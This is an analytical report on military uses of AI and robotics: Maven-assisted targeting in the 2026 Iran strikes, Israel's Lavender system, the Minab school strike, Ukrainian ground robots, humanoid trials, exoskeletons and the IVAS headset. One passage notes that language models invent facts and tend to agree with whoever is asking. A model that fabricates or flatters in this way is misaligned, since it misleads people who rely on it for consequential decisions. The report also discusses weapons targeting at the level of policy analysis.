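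Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 with them. "Process" presumably covers much more than strikes, but the increase still gives people more results to check. If each target needs ten minutes of human review, 1,000 targets require about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 require about 104. With only 21 reviewers, each of the 5,000 targets would get about two minutes.

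The United States first used Maven with Claude in a large war on 28 February 2026, when it and Israel attacked Iran. Most of what is known about Claude's part comes from a Washington Post report, which Ajker Patrika's *ইরানে মার্কিন হামলার কেন্দ্রীয় ভূমিকায় এআই, ব্যবহৃত হচ্ছে যেভাবে* summarises. Two of the three people familiar with Maven who spoke to the Post said that during planning, Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, given their precise coordinates and ranked them. One said the tools had turned weeks of planning into real-time operations and weakened Iran's ability to strike back. After the attacks began, the tools also assessed the results.

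US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An earlier article in The Decoder reported this figure separately from the hundreds of targets the system suggested. Some later accounts merge the two figures, including the same outlet's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has published how many of the targets struck came from the software, or how many of its suggestions officers rejected.

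Stanley, who runs the office responsible for Maven, said in September that the system had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. He called the result "magic on the battlefield". The total shows how fast the campaign moved, but not how many of the targets were correct or how many strikes the military could have managed without Maven. Pentagon officials, unnamed insiders and people involved in an internal investigation all describe Maven's use in planning a war, so that use is rated as confirmed, but its effect on the outcome is rated only as claimed.

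*Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, whose company makes Claude, did not know what role Claude had played in the attack on a school in Minab, discussed below. By then Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use, but the military kept using the model while looking for a replacement.

Language models can also invent facts, and they tend to agree with whoever is asking. According to Manson, the military knows about these faults but lacks adequate fixes. Because a model writes as fluently about bad evidence as about good, its summary of a seven-year-old photograph can read just like its summary of one taken yesterday. David Leslie, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, warned the Guardian of "cognitive off-loading", in which people feel detached from a decision because a machine has done the thinking.

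In June the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. These agents are programs that carry out a series of tasks with little prompting. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports that concerns about the power and governance of such agents persist. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports this warning from a hearing in Washington in September.

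People without a Pentagon contract can also use these models. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted an Iran-linked user who used Claude to track US naval forces, compile targeting material and research weaknesses in shipboard systems (Schuler, 2026, *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*). A commercial chatbot lacks Maven's classified feeds, but it can organise public information for people without a large intelligence staff.

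### Gospel and Lavender

Israeli officers have reportedly used software to select people as well as places. Most public knowledge of this comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli publications that work together. In November 2023, they described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings to bomb. The following April, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) described a system of that name, which gives people a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants. The Conversation explains that a third system, Where's Daddy?, alerts the military when someone on Lavender's list returns home, often to their family.

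Abraham relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had been directly involved with these systems. They said Lavender had listed up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man, and one source called the human role a "rubber stamp". The military reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At 20 seconds a name, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

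The sources were well placed to know, but they were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) did not verify their accounts. The Guardian published similar findings from the same six people, so its report is not separate confirmation. Some of the story has independent support. According to Transcend, which republished Abraham's article, the Israeli military itself had described the Gospel publicly. The commander of Israel's main signals intelligence unit had also argued, in a 2021 book under a pen name, for a machine that could generate thousands of targets. The book shows that a senior officer supported the idea, but not how carefully officers reviewed names during the war.

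According to Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*, the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists. It told the Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it had approved for attack. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military's position is that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of CNN's coverage, reports that the military also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully.

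Much of this reply is compatible with the allegations. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the decision, and the software's output was formally advice. The disagreement is mainly about how carefully officers checked the names, and the military could help settle it by releasing review times and the share of names that officers rejected. If about one name in ten was wrong and officers rejected almost none, their review caught few of the errors. Lavender's existence is well established, but the claims of 20-second reviews and a 10% error rate rest on the six sources.

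### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose 10,000 people live in an area and 100 of them are fighters. A system flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other people | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, or about 15%. As with Patriot in Iraq, wrong flags make up a large share because real targets are rare. The system still classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its maker could truthfully claim 95% accuracy. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

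The share of correct flags also depends on how common fighters are among the people the system screens. If 2,500 of the 10,000 people were fighters, the same software would produce 2,250 correct flags and 375 wrong ones, so 86% of its flags would be right. An army that tested the software on a group with many known fighters, then used it on a whole city, could find that a far smaller share of its flags were correct.

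Human review can help a lot if the reviewer has other evidence. In the first example, a reviewer who rejected 90% of the wrongly flagged names and kept 90% of the correct ones would raise the share of correct names from 15% to 62%, leaving 81 correct names and about 50 wrong ones.

According to Abraham's sources, officers checked a sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. Unlike the 90% in this example, that figure is the share of flags that were right, which is more useful to know. If it held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of the people listed would have had no such link. The error rate could rise, however, if commanders lowered the score needed to get on the list. The result also depends on what counts as a link, because a flag could be counted as correct even if it identified a police officer or civil servant on Hamas's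 payroll who had never fought.

Figures of this kind do not cover the other people in the building. An officer identified as A. told +972 that the military bombed suspected militants at home "as a first option". Such an attack could kill a family even if the target was identified correctly.

### The targeting doctrine of 2026

The unreleased targeting manual of April 2026 sets out official procedures for deciding what US forces attack. Bloomberg described it in the June report that NDTV published. The latest public version dates from 2018. The 2026 manual has a new chapter on the future of targeting, which predicts a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

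The chapter also makes a more far-reaching claim, that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It presents this only as a possibility, and a chapter about the future does not authorise anyone to use such a system. But commanders and procurement officers take their planning assumptions from doctrine, so the sentence makes it easier for them to argue for weapons that can act without human approval.

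But the manual also tells the military to avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls dependence on AI alone a serious moral and legal problem that requires clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. An appendix warns that automation cannot replace human thinking, and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. The manual also has new material on reducing civilian harm. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a process lasting several years, and it is unclear whether they reflect anything learned in Iran.

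The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". This is easier to defend for "strike" than for "select", because when Maven suggests hundreds of targets, officers make the final selection but the software determines which options they see.

*Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes an earlier 230-page Pentagon manual that warned, in bold type, that carelessness in developing targets could have strategic consequences for the United States. The 2026 manual calls for the same care from staff who may have far more candidate targets to review.

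### Can these tools reduce civilian harm?

It is reasonable to argue that AI can help prevent wrongful strikes, because many begin with bad information and software can compare more sources than any analyst has time to read. The 2026 manual predicts that AI will corroborate data by comparing several platforms. Some targeting experts suggest checking every target automatically against public sources such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancy to a person. Faster processing could also give staff more time for difficult cases, provided that commanders don't use the time saved to strike more targets.

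The attack on Minab, in southern Iran, is the best-documented test of this argument. On 28 February, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school there, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, draws on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry's report.

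The building stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed it as military, although satellite images had shown otherwise for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* mentions walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An analyst noted the changes in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. According to The Decoder, that database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record.

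When the administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, staff had less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian protection staff, and those who remained never reviewed the site. Target vetting, a further check, is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

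This evidence does not show that AI chose the school, but the software may still have contributed to the error. Staff apparently took the lack of a warning as reassurance, a form of automation bias, although Palantir says the system was not responsible for giving such warnings. In the Minab case the official record was wrong, so faster software could only pass the error on sooner, whereas the Vincennes crew overlooked correct information from their computer.

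Old data caused problems before Maven. In the mid-2010s, some US target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. An automatic comparison with recent images or public maps might well have caught the error at Minab. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. These tools are the strongest point for the harm-reduction argument, but so far there are only claims about how well they work.

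Selecting targets faster can cancel out an improvement in accuracy by allowing more strikes. If 1% of targets are wrong, 1,000 strikes include 10 mistakes and 5,000 include 50. The error rate would have to fall to 0.2% to keep the number of mistakes at 10 in 5,000 strikes.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths does not by itself prove that Maven caused more of them, because a military may bomb more, or bomb more crowded places, for other reasons. A fair comparison would measure civilian deaths and mistaken targets per strike in similar operations with and without the software. It would also include the number of strikes that commanders cancelled because Maven alerted them to civilians, which the Pentagon has not published.

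## How close are robot soldiers to combat?

Ground robots already take part in combat in Ukraine, but most are low wheeled or tracked vehicles that carry supplies. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,398 missions by uncrewed ground vehicles in October 2026, about 1,000 a day. Humanoid robots are still in trials, and there is no good evidence that one has fired a weapon in a war.

### What ground robots do in Ukraine

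Small attack drones have made it too dangerous to drive ordinary vehicles close to the front, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Ukrainian brigades therefore use robots with no driver on board to deliver ammunition, food and water and to bring back the wounded. Other robots lay or clear mines, scout, launch aerial drones or carry a machine gun.

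Missions have risen every month this year, from 7,511 in January to 16,663 in June and 31,398 in October, according to ministry figures in 24 Kanal's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026). Robots typically carry 200 to 300 kg per trip, and by the summer the ministry had contracted more than 22,000 of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025 (*UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year*, 2026).

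Some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. In *War robotics*, Yehorov put the total for November 2025 at nearly 2,000, less than 1% of all uncrewed missions. If that is right, missions nearly quadrupled in two months and then took nine more months to quadruple again. Units earn points for each confirmed mission and can spend them on drones, jammers and more robots, so they have good reason to log every trip.

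The older figures are at least consistent with each other. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said ground robots delivered nearly 300,000 kg of supplies in October 2025, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Ukraine's Drone Force hits 77,000 enemy targets in October*. At about 2,000 missions a month, that would be roughly 150 kg per mission.

The ministry has not said exactly what share of missions were for logistics. ABC Color's *Los drones terrestres ucranianos cumplieron en octubre 31.398 misiones en la guerra* (2026) quotes it describing the whole October total as "logistics and evacuation missions". The Kyiv Independent says the vast majority of missions are simple supply runs, but lists strikes among the robots' other work. The number of armed missions is therefore unknown, and the October total may not include any.

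The total doesn't give a loss rate either, because units log only successful missions. If all 22,000 vehicles had arrived and survived, each would have made fewer than 1.5 successful trips in October. Many must have gone undelivered, sat idle, failed on the way or been destroyed. Ukraine does publish figures for Russian losses. Its drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between 1 January and 23 November, including 466 in October, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). Specialists checked a video of each hit, but they work for the Ukrainian side, and nobody outside Russia knows how many robots Russia sent.

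Most of this work is probably done by remote control, though there is no published figure. Yehorov describes the Lyut, a four-wheeled machine-gun platform, as remotely controlled, and the ministry reports a constant need for trained operators. Russia has reportedly gone further with the Kurier, which The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* calls an autonomous mortar that loads and fires "without human input". But a mortar can load and fire automatically at coordinates a person has entered, so this claim does not show that the Kurier chooses targets.

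### Assaults and surrenders

Ukrainian units say they have carried out several attacks using robots without infantry. The Khartiia brigade said it made one near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024, using only ground robots and aerial drones. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said its robots and drones had captured a position and taken prisoners. Operators controlled the machines from farther back, and soldiers may still have had to occupy the ground.

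Robots have also defended positions. *Україна випробовує гуманоїдних роботів Phantom MK-1* reports a claim by Ukraine's Third Army Corps that a DevDroid robot with a heavy machine gun went on duty in place of infantry over 45 days and suppressed Russian attempts to break through. Operators controlled it throughout.

In late January 2026, three Russian soldiers came out of a ruined building and surrendered to an armed ground robot, according to *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), The Independent (Uganda)'s reprint of a TIME article. The robot's operators could see the soldiers and decide not to fire, so the soldiers were surrendering to the people controlling it.

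More recently, Ukraine used 28 ground robots in an assault near Lyman. 24 Kanal reports that the assault stunned Russian war correspondents, but does not say whether soldiers also took part. Because the Russian side also described the attack, the use of ground robots in assaults rates as confirmed in combat. Assaults by robots alone rate as claimed.

Assaults without infantry are probably not yet routine. In September, Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said he wanted one within a year (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*). He presumably meant something larger than the attacks brigades have already announced.

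### Why SWORDS and Uran-9 disappointed

The US Army sent three armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq in 2007. Each was a small tracked machine, adapted from a bomb-disposal robot, with a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired remotely. They never fired in combat. Popular Mechanics reported in 2008 that the Army had kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags. Used that way, they offered little more than a remotely controlled gun on a tripod. An Army official said the gun had moved when nobody intended it to, and later accounts traced the movements to hardware faults in tests before the robots went to Iraq.

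Russia's Uran-9 is much larger, a tracked vehicle of roughly ten tonnes with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. Russia tested it in Syria, and in 2018 a researcher from one of the defence ministry's institutes told a conference what had gone wrong. Operators could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away when it was among buildings. They lost contact 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The vehicle could not fire accurately while moving, and parts of its suspension and gun failed. This account is credible because the ministry had no reason to publicise the faults.

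Commanders did not trust SWORDS enough to use it as intended. Uran-9 was tried and performed badly. Ukraine's supply robots face the same radio problems but do simpler work. If an unarmed cart loses contact, it can stop where it is and the army risks losing only the cart and its load, whereas a ten-tonne vehicle like Uran-9 becomes an expensive target if it stops for an hour and a half.

### Robot dogs with guns

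A four-legged robot can climb stairs and cross rubble that would stop a small wheeled one. The US company Ghost Robotics exhibited a robot dog with a rifle on its back in 2021, and the US Army tested one with an AI-assisted gun turret in the Middle East in 2024. The US military is also testing them for reconnaissance, according to Semafor.

Chinese troops brought a robot dog carrying an automatic rifle to an exercise in Cambodia in May 2024. The Next Web reports that WuBa Intelligent Tech, which makes four-legged robots called RoboWolf, has raised about $69 million with backing from the state arms manufacturer NORINCO. The investment suggests serious interest in the robots, but it isn't evidence that they work under fire.

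Armed robot dogs have been demonstrated in both countries. An exercise can show that the robot walks and the gun fires, but there is no well-documented case of one fighting in a war. The gun and ammunition take up much of the weight a small robot can carry, and the extra weight shortens its battery life.

### What Phantom did in Ukraine

The humanoid closest to military use is probably the Phantom MK-1, made by Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up. It is about 1.75 metres tall, weighs 80 kg and has five-fingered hands. Foundation sent two to Ukraine in February 2026 and says this was the first known deployment of humanoids on a battlefield.

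Accounts of the robots' work in Ukraine differ, mainly because they draw on interviews from different months. In March TIME described a plan, writing that the robots had gone "initially for frontline-reconnaissance support". By May, Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, had described results to CNBC. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* (2026), which summarises CNBC's report, the robots mostly did logistics work in dangerous areas. Világgazdaság's *Donald Trump humanoid robotjai már az ukrán fronton vannak* (2026) adds that they could collect supplies dropped from the air and carry them over the ground. In a September interview for Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, Pathak said only that the robots moved objects around.

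RBC-Ukraine goes further than these accounts, stating that the humanoids mainly delivered ammunition and supplies to positions under fire. This is doubtful because UNITED24 Media wrote that Foundation hoped to deploy the robots closer to the front eventually, which suggests that the first trials took place some distance behind it. Ukraine's defence ministry declined to comment, according to prm.ua. The trials certainly happened, but claims about how well the robots performed remain unconfirmed.

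The sources also disagree about how much a Phantom can carry. Militarnyi, following CNBC, gives about 20 kg, and The Next Web gives nearly the same figure. Hindustan Times and the Ukrainian article that described the DevDroid robot both give 40 kg. The Ukrainian article bases its account of Phantom on TIME, but TIME's article gives no load for the MK-1, so the 40 kg must come from elsewhere.

Foundation's plans for the next model do not settle whether the first can carry 20 kg or 40 kg. Pathak told CNBC that the next model would carry twice as much as the first. TIME gave its planned load as 175 lb (79 kg), which is about twice 40 kg but four times 20 kg. Perhaps 40 kg is the design limit and 20 kg is what the robot can manage in the field, but that is a guess. The 20 kg figure is safer for judging the trials because CNBC reported it as one of the limits on using the robot in Ukraine.

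The MK-1 is not waterproof, and its battery does not last long enough for large-scale use. It also falls over, and TIME's reporter saw a Phantom collapse more than once on a visit to the company's headquarters. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that the trials showed the robot needs stronger joints and must be able to get up by itself.

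Foundation presented the MK-2 in November, about seven months after the date TIME had been given. The company says the robot resists rain and dust, carries 91 kg and has parts that cost half as much. It expects early production to begin in 2027. No field trial of the MK-2 has been published.

### Contracts, arms and unpaid wages

The $24 million Pentagon contract that news reports often credit to Foundation is the total of several research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to TIME. These are not orders for robot soldiers. In November CNBC reported that the $24 million referred to contracts held by Boardwalk Robotics, a company that Foundation bought in late 2024 (UA.News' *Foundation failed to pay salaries, CEO borrowed $4.6 million from company* (2026)). The Next Web had said earlier that only some of the contracts were inherited. In both accounts, the sum is weak evidence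 that the Pentagon has judged Phantom ready for war.

Foundation co-founder Mike LeBlanc said in The San Francisco Standard's *An SF startup is pitching Trump on militarizing humanoid robots* (2025) that the company was already willing to arm its robots, although it was not testing an armed version then. TIME later saw one of its Phantom robots hold several guns at the company's headquarters. Foundation was also due to begin tests with a Marine Corps course in which robots would learn to place explosives on doors.

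In July 2026 Pathak told Euronews that he expected to start testing weapons on the robots "as early as next year". Politis' headline, *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* (2026), turned this into a possible deployment date, which is a much stronger claim. Foundation says a person will keep the final decision on using force. InternetUA reports that Foundation's defence work currently focuses on logistics.

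The company may miss this schedule. It aimed to build 10,000 robots by the end of 2026, but had deployed about ten by September, and Pathak conceded that its earlier targets were "pretty ambitious". It failed to pay wages in October. Mint's *After missing salary, employees at Indian-origin CEO's robotic soldier startup* reports that by late November its staff had also lost their health benefits while they waited for a South Korean investor's money. Its promises deserve extra caution because its earlier fundraising material claimed an investment and a $300 million order from General Motors, which denied both, according to The Next Web.

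Brave1, the Ukrainian state-backed body that supports defence start-ups, has announced a grant competition to develop humanoid robots for the armed forces. According to Everhem's *Why Send Humans When You Can Build Droids*, the most specific account but a weak source, the aim is to replace soldiers at the front line. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expected simpler machines to keep their cost advantage. Fedorov told Livingstone that he wanted "humanoid-like" robots on the battlefield within six months, or by about the end of March 2027. A few prototypes might meet that deadline, since two Phantoms have already been to Ukraine, but useful numbers of combat-ready machines almost certainly won't.

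China's humanoids are no closer to combat, as far as outsiders can tell. The Next Web mentions one that copied an operator's movements at a military cadets' event in Nanjing. It also notes that France 24 showed that viral videos of a Chinese humanoid army were AI-generated.

### What a human shape costs

A humanoid must balance on two small feet, and firing a gun makes this harder. Suppose that automatic fire pushes an 80 kg robot backwards with an average force of 80 newtons at a height of 1.4 metres, which produces a turning effect of 112 newton-metres. If the robot stands upright with its centre of mass 12 cm in front of its heels, its weight can resist only about 94 newton-metres, so it will tip over unless it leans forward or steps back. It must be able to do this even on mud that may give way. If the same gun were mounted 0.7 metres above the ground on a vehicle of the same weight,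 with wheels a metre apart, the turning effect would be 56 newton-metres and the vehicle could resist about 390.

A legged robot also uses energy while standing still, because its motors must usually keep working to hold up its joints. A robot that draws 500 watts would empty a one-kilowatt-hour battery in two hours, even if it spent most of that time waiting. A parked vehicle needs power only for its radio and sensors, which makes it better suited to guarding a position for days.

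Hands are the main reason to build a humanoid robot, and they are among the hardest parts to build. Clearing a jammed rifle in the rain takes much more precision than picking up a crate, because the robot has to notice when a part slips and adjust its grip. Foundation says its new software can learn a task from as few as 60 demonstrations. That may be enough for a known object in a familiar place, but Hindustan Times points out that a robot that learns this way is still far from working alone for long periods in unfamiliar surroundings. Pathak told the paper that working alone like that would take an AI model with a very good understanding of physics and movement.

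Humanoid robots are supposed to be most useful in bunkers and buildings, but these block radio signals. A fibre-optic cable, like those on some drones, would avoid that problem but could catch on doors and stairs. An operator cannot balance the robot over a delayed or broken link, so it must balance itself. If it must also choose its route and handle objects without help, its software has to do far more than keep a supply cart on a track.

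Repair is also a concern, since TIME reports that a Phantom has about 20 motors and that a minor fault in one can make the robot useless. If each motor has a 99% chance of surviving a mission and failures are independent, all 20 will survive about 82% of the time. For a vehicle with four such motors, the figure is 96%. Spare parts could also be a problem, because Foundation buys some from China and the United States banned imports of most new humanoid models in July.

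| Body | What it does well | Main weaknesses | Evidence for armed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels or tracks | Heavy loads, steady gun mount | Stairs, doors, deep rubble | Confirmed in combat |
| Four legs | Stairs and rubble | Small loads, short battery life, usually no hands | Demonstrated |
| Humanoid | Could use stairs, doors and human tools | Balance, battery, cost, many moving parts | Claimed, with weapon tests planned |

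LeBlanc argues for humanoids because armies already own huge numbers of weapons and vehicles made for human bodies. A robot with hands could use an existing grenade launcher or drive an existing Humvee. Pathak adds that a humanoid could walk into a building and go directly to a target, so an army would not have to bomb the whole building. A human shape also suits doors, ladders and low bunkers. But armies can bolt an existing machine gun to a tracked robot, as Ukraine has done, and a four-legged robot can climb most stairs. The human shape matters most when a job needs both legs and hands, such as placing a charge on an upstairs door.

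Supplying troops isn't usually such a job. An ordinary Ukrainian ground robot could carry 250 kg of supplies to a position two kilometres away in a single trip. A Phantom carrying 20 kg would need 13 trips, and at its top speed of 1.7 metres per second it would spend eight and a half hours walking, exposed to drones much of the time. At 40 kg it would still need seven trips.

The cost difference is just as large. A Phantom costs about $150,000. If it survived 20 deliveries of 20 kg each, the robot alone would add $375 to the cost of every kilogram delivered. A wheeled vehicle that had the same price and survived as many trips would add $30, because it could carry 250 kg each time. Pathak expects the price of a Phantom to fall below $20,000 once Foundation has built half a million, but the company had deployed about ten. At $20,000, a Phantom would add $50 per kilogram, still more than the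 wheeled vehicle.

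## What has research on enhancing human soldiers achieved?

Armed forces were trying to improve human soldiers long before they had robots that could replace them. German troops took methamphetamine in the Second World War, and the US Air Force later gave amphetamines to tired pilots. Researchers have since worked on exoskeletons, augmented-reality headsets, devices that act on the nervous system, and genetic changes, but only stimulants have been used in combat for decades.

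### Exoskeletons

American soldiers in Afghanistan carried about 22 kg of equipment on average and up to 34 kg in emergencies, according to *Energy Expenditure of Special Forces Soldiers in Relation to Equipment Load*. Some exoskeletons have rigid legs that pass part of the load to the ground. Others leave the load on the soldier's back and help a joint move, for example by pushing the ankle at the end of each step. The soldier also has to carry the exoskeleton, so the net benefit of either kind is the effort it saves minus the effort of wearing it.

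Researchers usually measure effort by how much oxygen a person uses. *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* cites savings of up to 22% compared with wearing a device that gives no assistance, and up to 15% compared with wearing no device. If both figures describe the same exoskeleton, and walking with a load but no exoskeleton takes 100 units of energy, the wearer uses 85 units with the motors on and 109 with them off. The motors save 24 units, but 9 of those only offset the burden of wearing the device, so a manufacturer who advertised the 22% would overstate the benefit.

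A kilogram carried at the waist or on the back raises the energy used in walking by about 2%, and a kilogram farther from the body's centre of gravity raises it more. *Autonomous exoskeleton reduces metabolic cost of human walking during load carriage* (Mooney, Rouse and Herr, 2014) includes this effect in a formula called the Augmentation Factor. The formula divides the mechanical power that a device adds by the efficiency of human muscle, about 0.41, then subtracts a penalty for each part's weight. The penalty for a kilogram on the foot is more than four times that for a kilogram at the waist. The paper's battery-powered ankle device supplied 23 watts, which would save the body about 56 watts if the device weighed nothing. Seven people who used it while wearing a 23 kg vest saved 36 watts, or about 8%. Carrying the device probably accounts for much of the difference.

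Rigid prototypes have done badly by this measure. Walsh and colleagues built one that transferred 80% of a 36 kg load to the ground, but its wearer used 10% more energy. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Exoskeleton technology reduces soldier fatigue and injury* reports a more favourable claim by the developer of the Human Universal Load Carrier (HULC), that people wearing it used 5 to 12% less oxygen when walking without a load and saved more when carrying one. The US Army then paid Lockheed Martin $1.1 million to develop and test a tougher version, according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

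Army researchers got a very different result with a prototype lower-body exoskeleton. In *Effects of a lower-body exoskeleton device on metabolic cost and gait biomechanics*, Gregorczyk, Hasselquist and colleagues (2010) had nine Army participants walk with loads of 20, 40 and 55 kg. They found that participants wearing the exoskeleton used 60% more oxygen per kilogram of body weight and 41% more per kilogram of total weight. These figures imply that the exoskeleton added about 13% to the total weight, or roughly 16 kg for an 80 kg soldier with an average load. If oxygen use rises by 2% per added kilogram, the extra weight explains at most about half of the 60% increase. The rest probably came from where the weight sat and from changes in how participants walked, since they bent forward more and struck the ground harder with their heels.

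Soft suits avoid much of this burden by replacing the frame with fabric and cables that pull on the joints. In *A biologically-inspired multi-joint soft exosuit that can reduce the energy cost* (2016), seven people carried loads of 30% of their body weight. They used about 14% less energy with the suit switched on than with it switched off. The saving fell to about 7% when the researchers reduced the load in the switched-off test by the weight of the suit.

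Sefton, Neal and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of a commercial lower extremity exoskeleton on metabolic load*, tested a powered ankle device on nine volunteers who walked uphill on a treadmill in a warm, humid room, carrying loaded rucksacks. They used 9.74 kilocalories a minute with the device and 10.80 without it, or about 10% less. But their individual times averaged 24 minutes with the device and 25 without, so they did not last longer on average. Five people lasted longer with it, three stopped sooner, and one completed the full 40 minutes both times. Of the three who stopped sooner, one had foot pain and another kept tripping.

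Sefton and colleagues also report a lower average body temperature with the exoskeleton. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the volunteers were already slightly cooler before the exoskeleton sessions began, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared equal walking times.

The most ambitious military suit failed as a complete system. US Special Operations Command announced the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit (TALOS) in 2013, after a commando died in a hostage rescue in Afghanistan. The command wanted one suit with body armour, a powered exoskeleton to carry it, sensors, displays and a power supply. In 2019 its acquisition chief, James Smith, said the prototype was unsuitable for close combat, and the command kept only some of the components for other uses. Power had been a persistent problem because more armour needs stronger motors, which need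 bigger batteries, which the suit must also carry.

Independent tests of powered exoskeletons for marching soldiers have found modest energy savings at best. There is no good public evidence that any army routinely issues them to its infantry. Light back supports for soldiers who load shells or move supplies may be useful sooner, because those soldiers can take them off before a fight.

### IVAS: a headset for 100,000 soldiers

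The US Army wanted its Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) to combine night vision, maps and the positions of friendly troops in one display in front of a soldier's eyes. Microsoft adapted the headset from its HoloLens goggles and connected it to a computer and radio on the soldier's body. The headset could show the picture from a rifle's sight, so a soldier could aim without looking along the barrel. In March 2021 the Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $21.88 billion, as MeriTalk reported. The Army hoped to equip more than 100,000 soldiers.

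A year later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) reported that officials had surveyed soldiers about the headset without deciding what level of acceptance would be enough. It warned that the Army could waste the whole $21.88 billion. According to FedScoop's *Army's futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B*, the Army called this "inflammatory". The Army was right that the figure was unrealistic, since it was a ceiling and actual spending stayed far below it. The auditors' main criticism was stronger, because without a minimum standard the Army could go ahead with the purchase however badly soldiers rated the headset.

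*Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes the most informative trial, held at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its existing equipment, and was more successful with the existing equipment. Soldiers moving and firing in pairs on a range hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical problem, such as dizziness, headache, nausea or neck strain.

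Bloomberg's *Microsoft's Army Goggles Left US Soldiers With Nausea, Headaches in Test* (2022) adds that, among the soldiers who felt discomfort while using the headset, more than 80% had symptoms in under three hours. This is a serious defect in equipment for missions that last three days.

In December 2020, some 18 months before this trial, the Pentagon had authorised the Army to buy up to 10,000 headsets. Microsoft then made nearly 10,000 in two versions, 1.0 and 1.1. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Army never ran an operational test of version 1.1. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes all these headsets as obsolete and in storage. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) estimates the programme's cost at $1.8 billion, about 8% of the contract ceiling.

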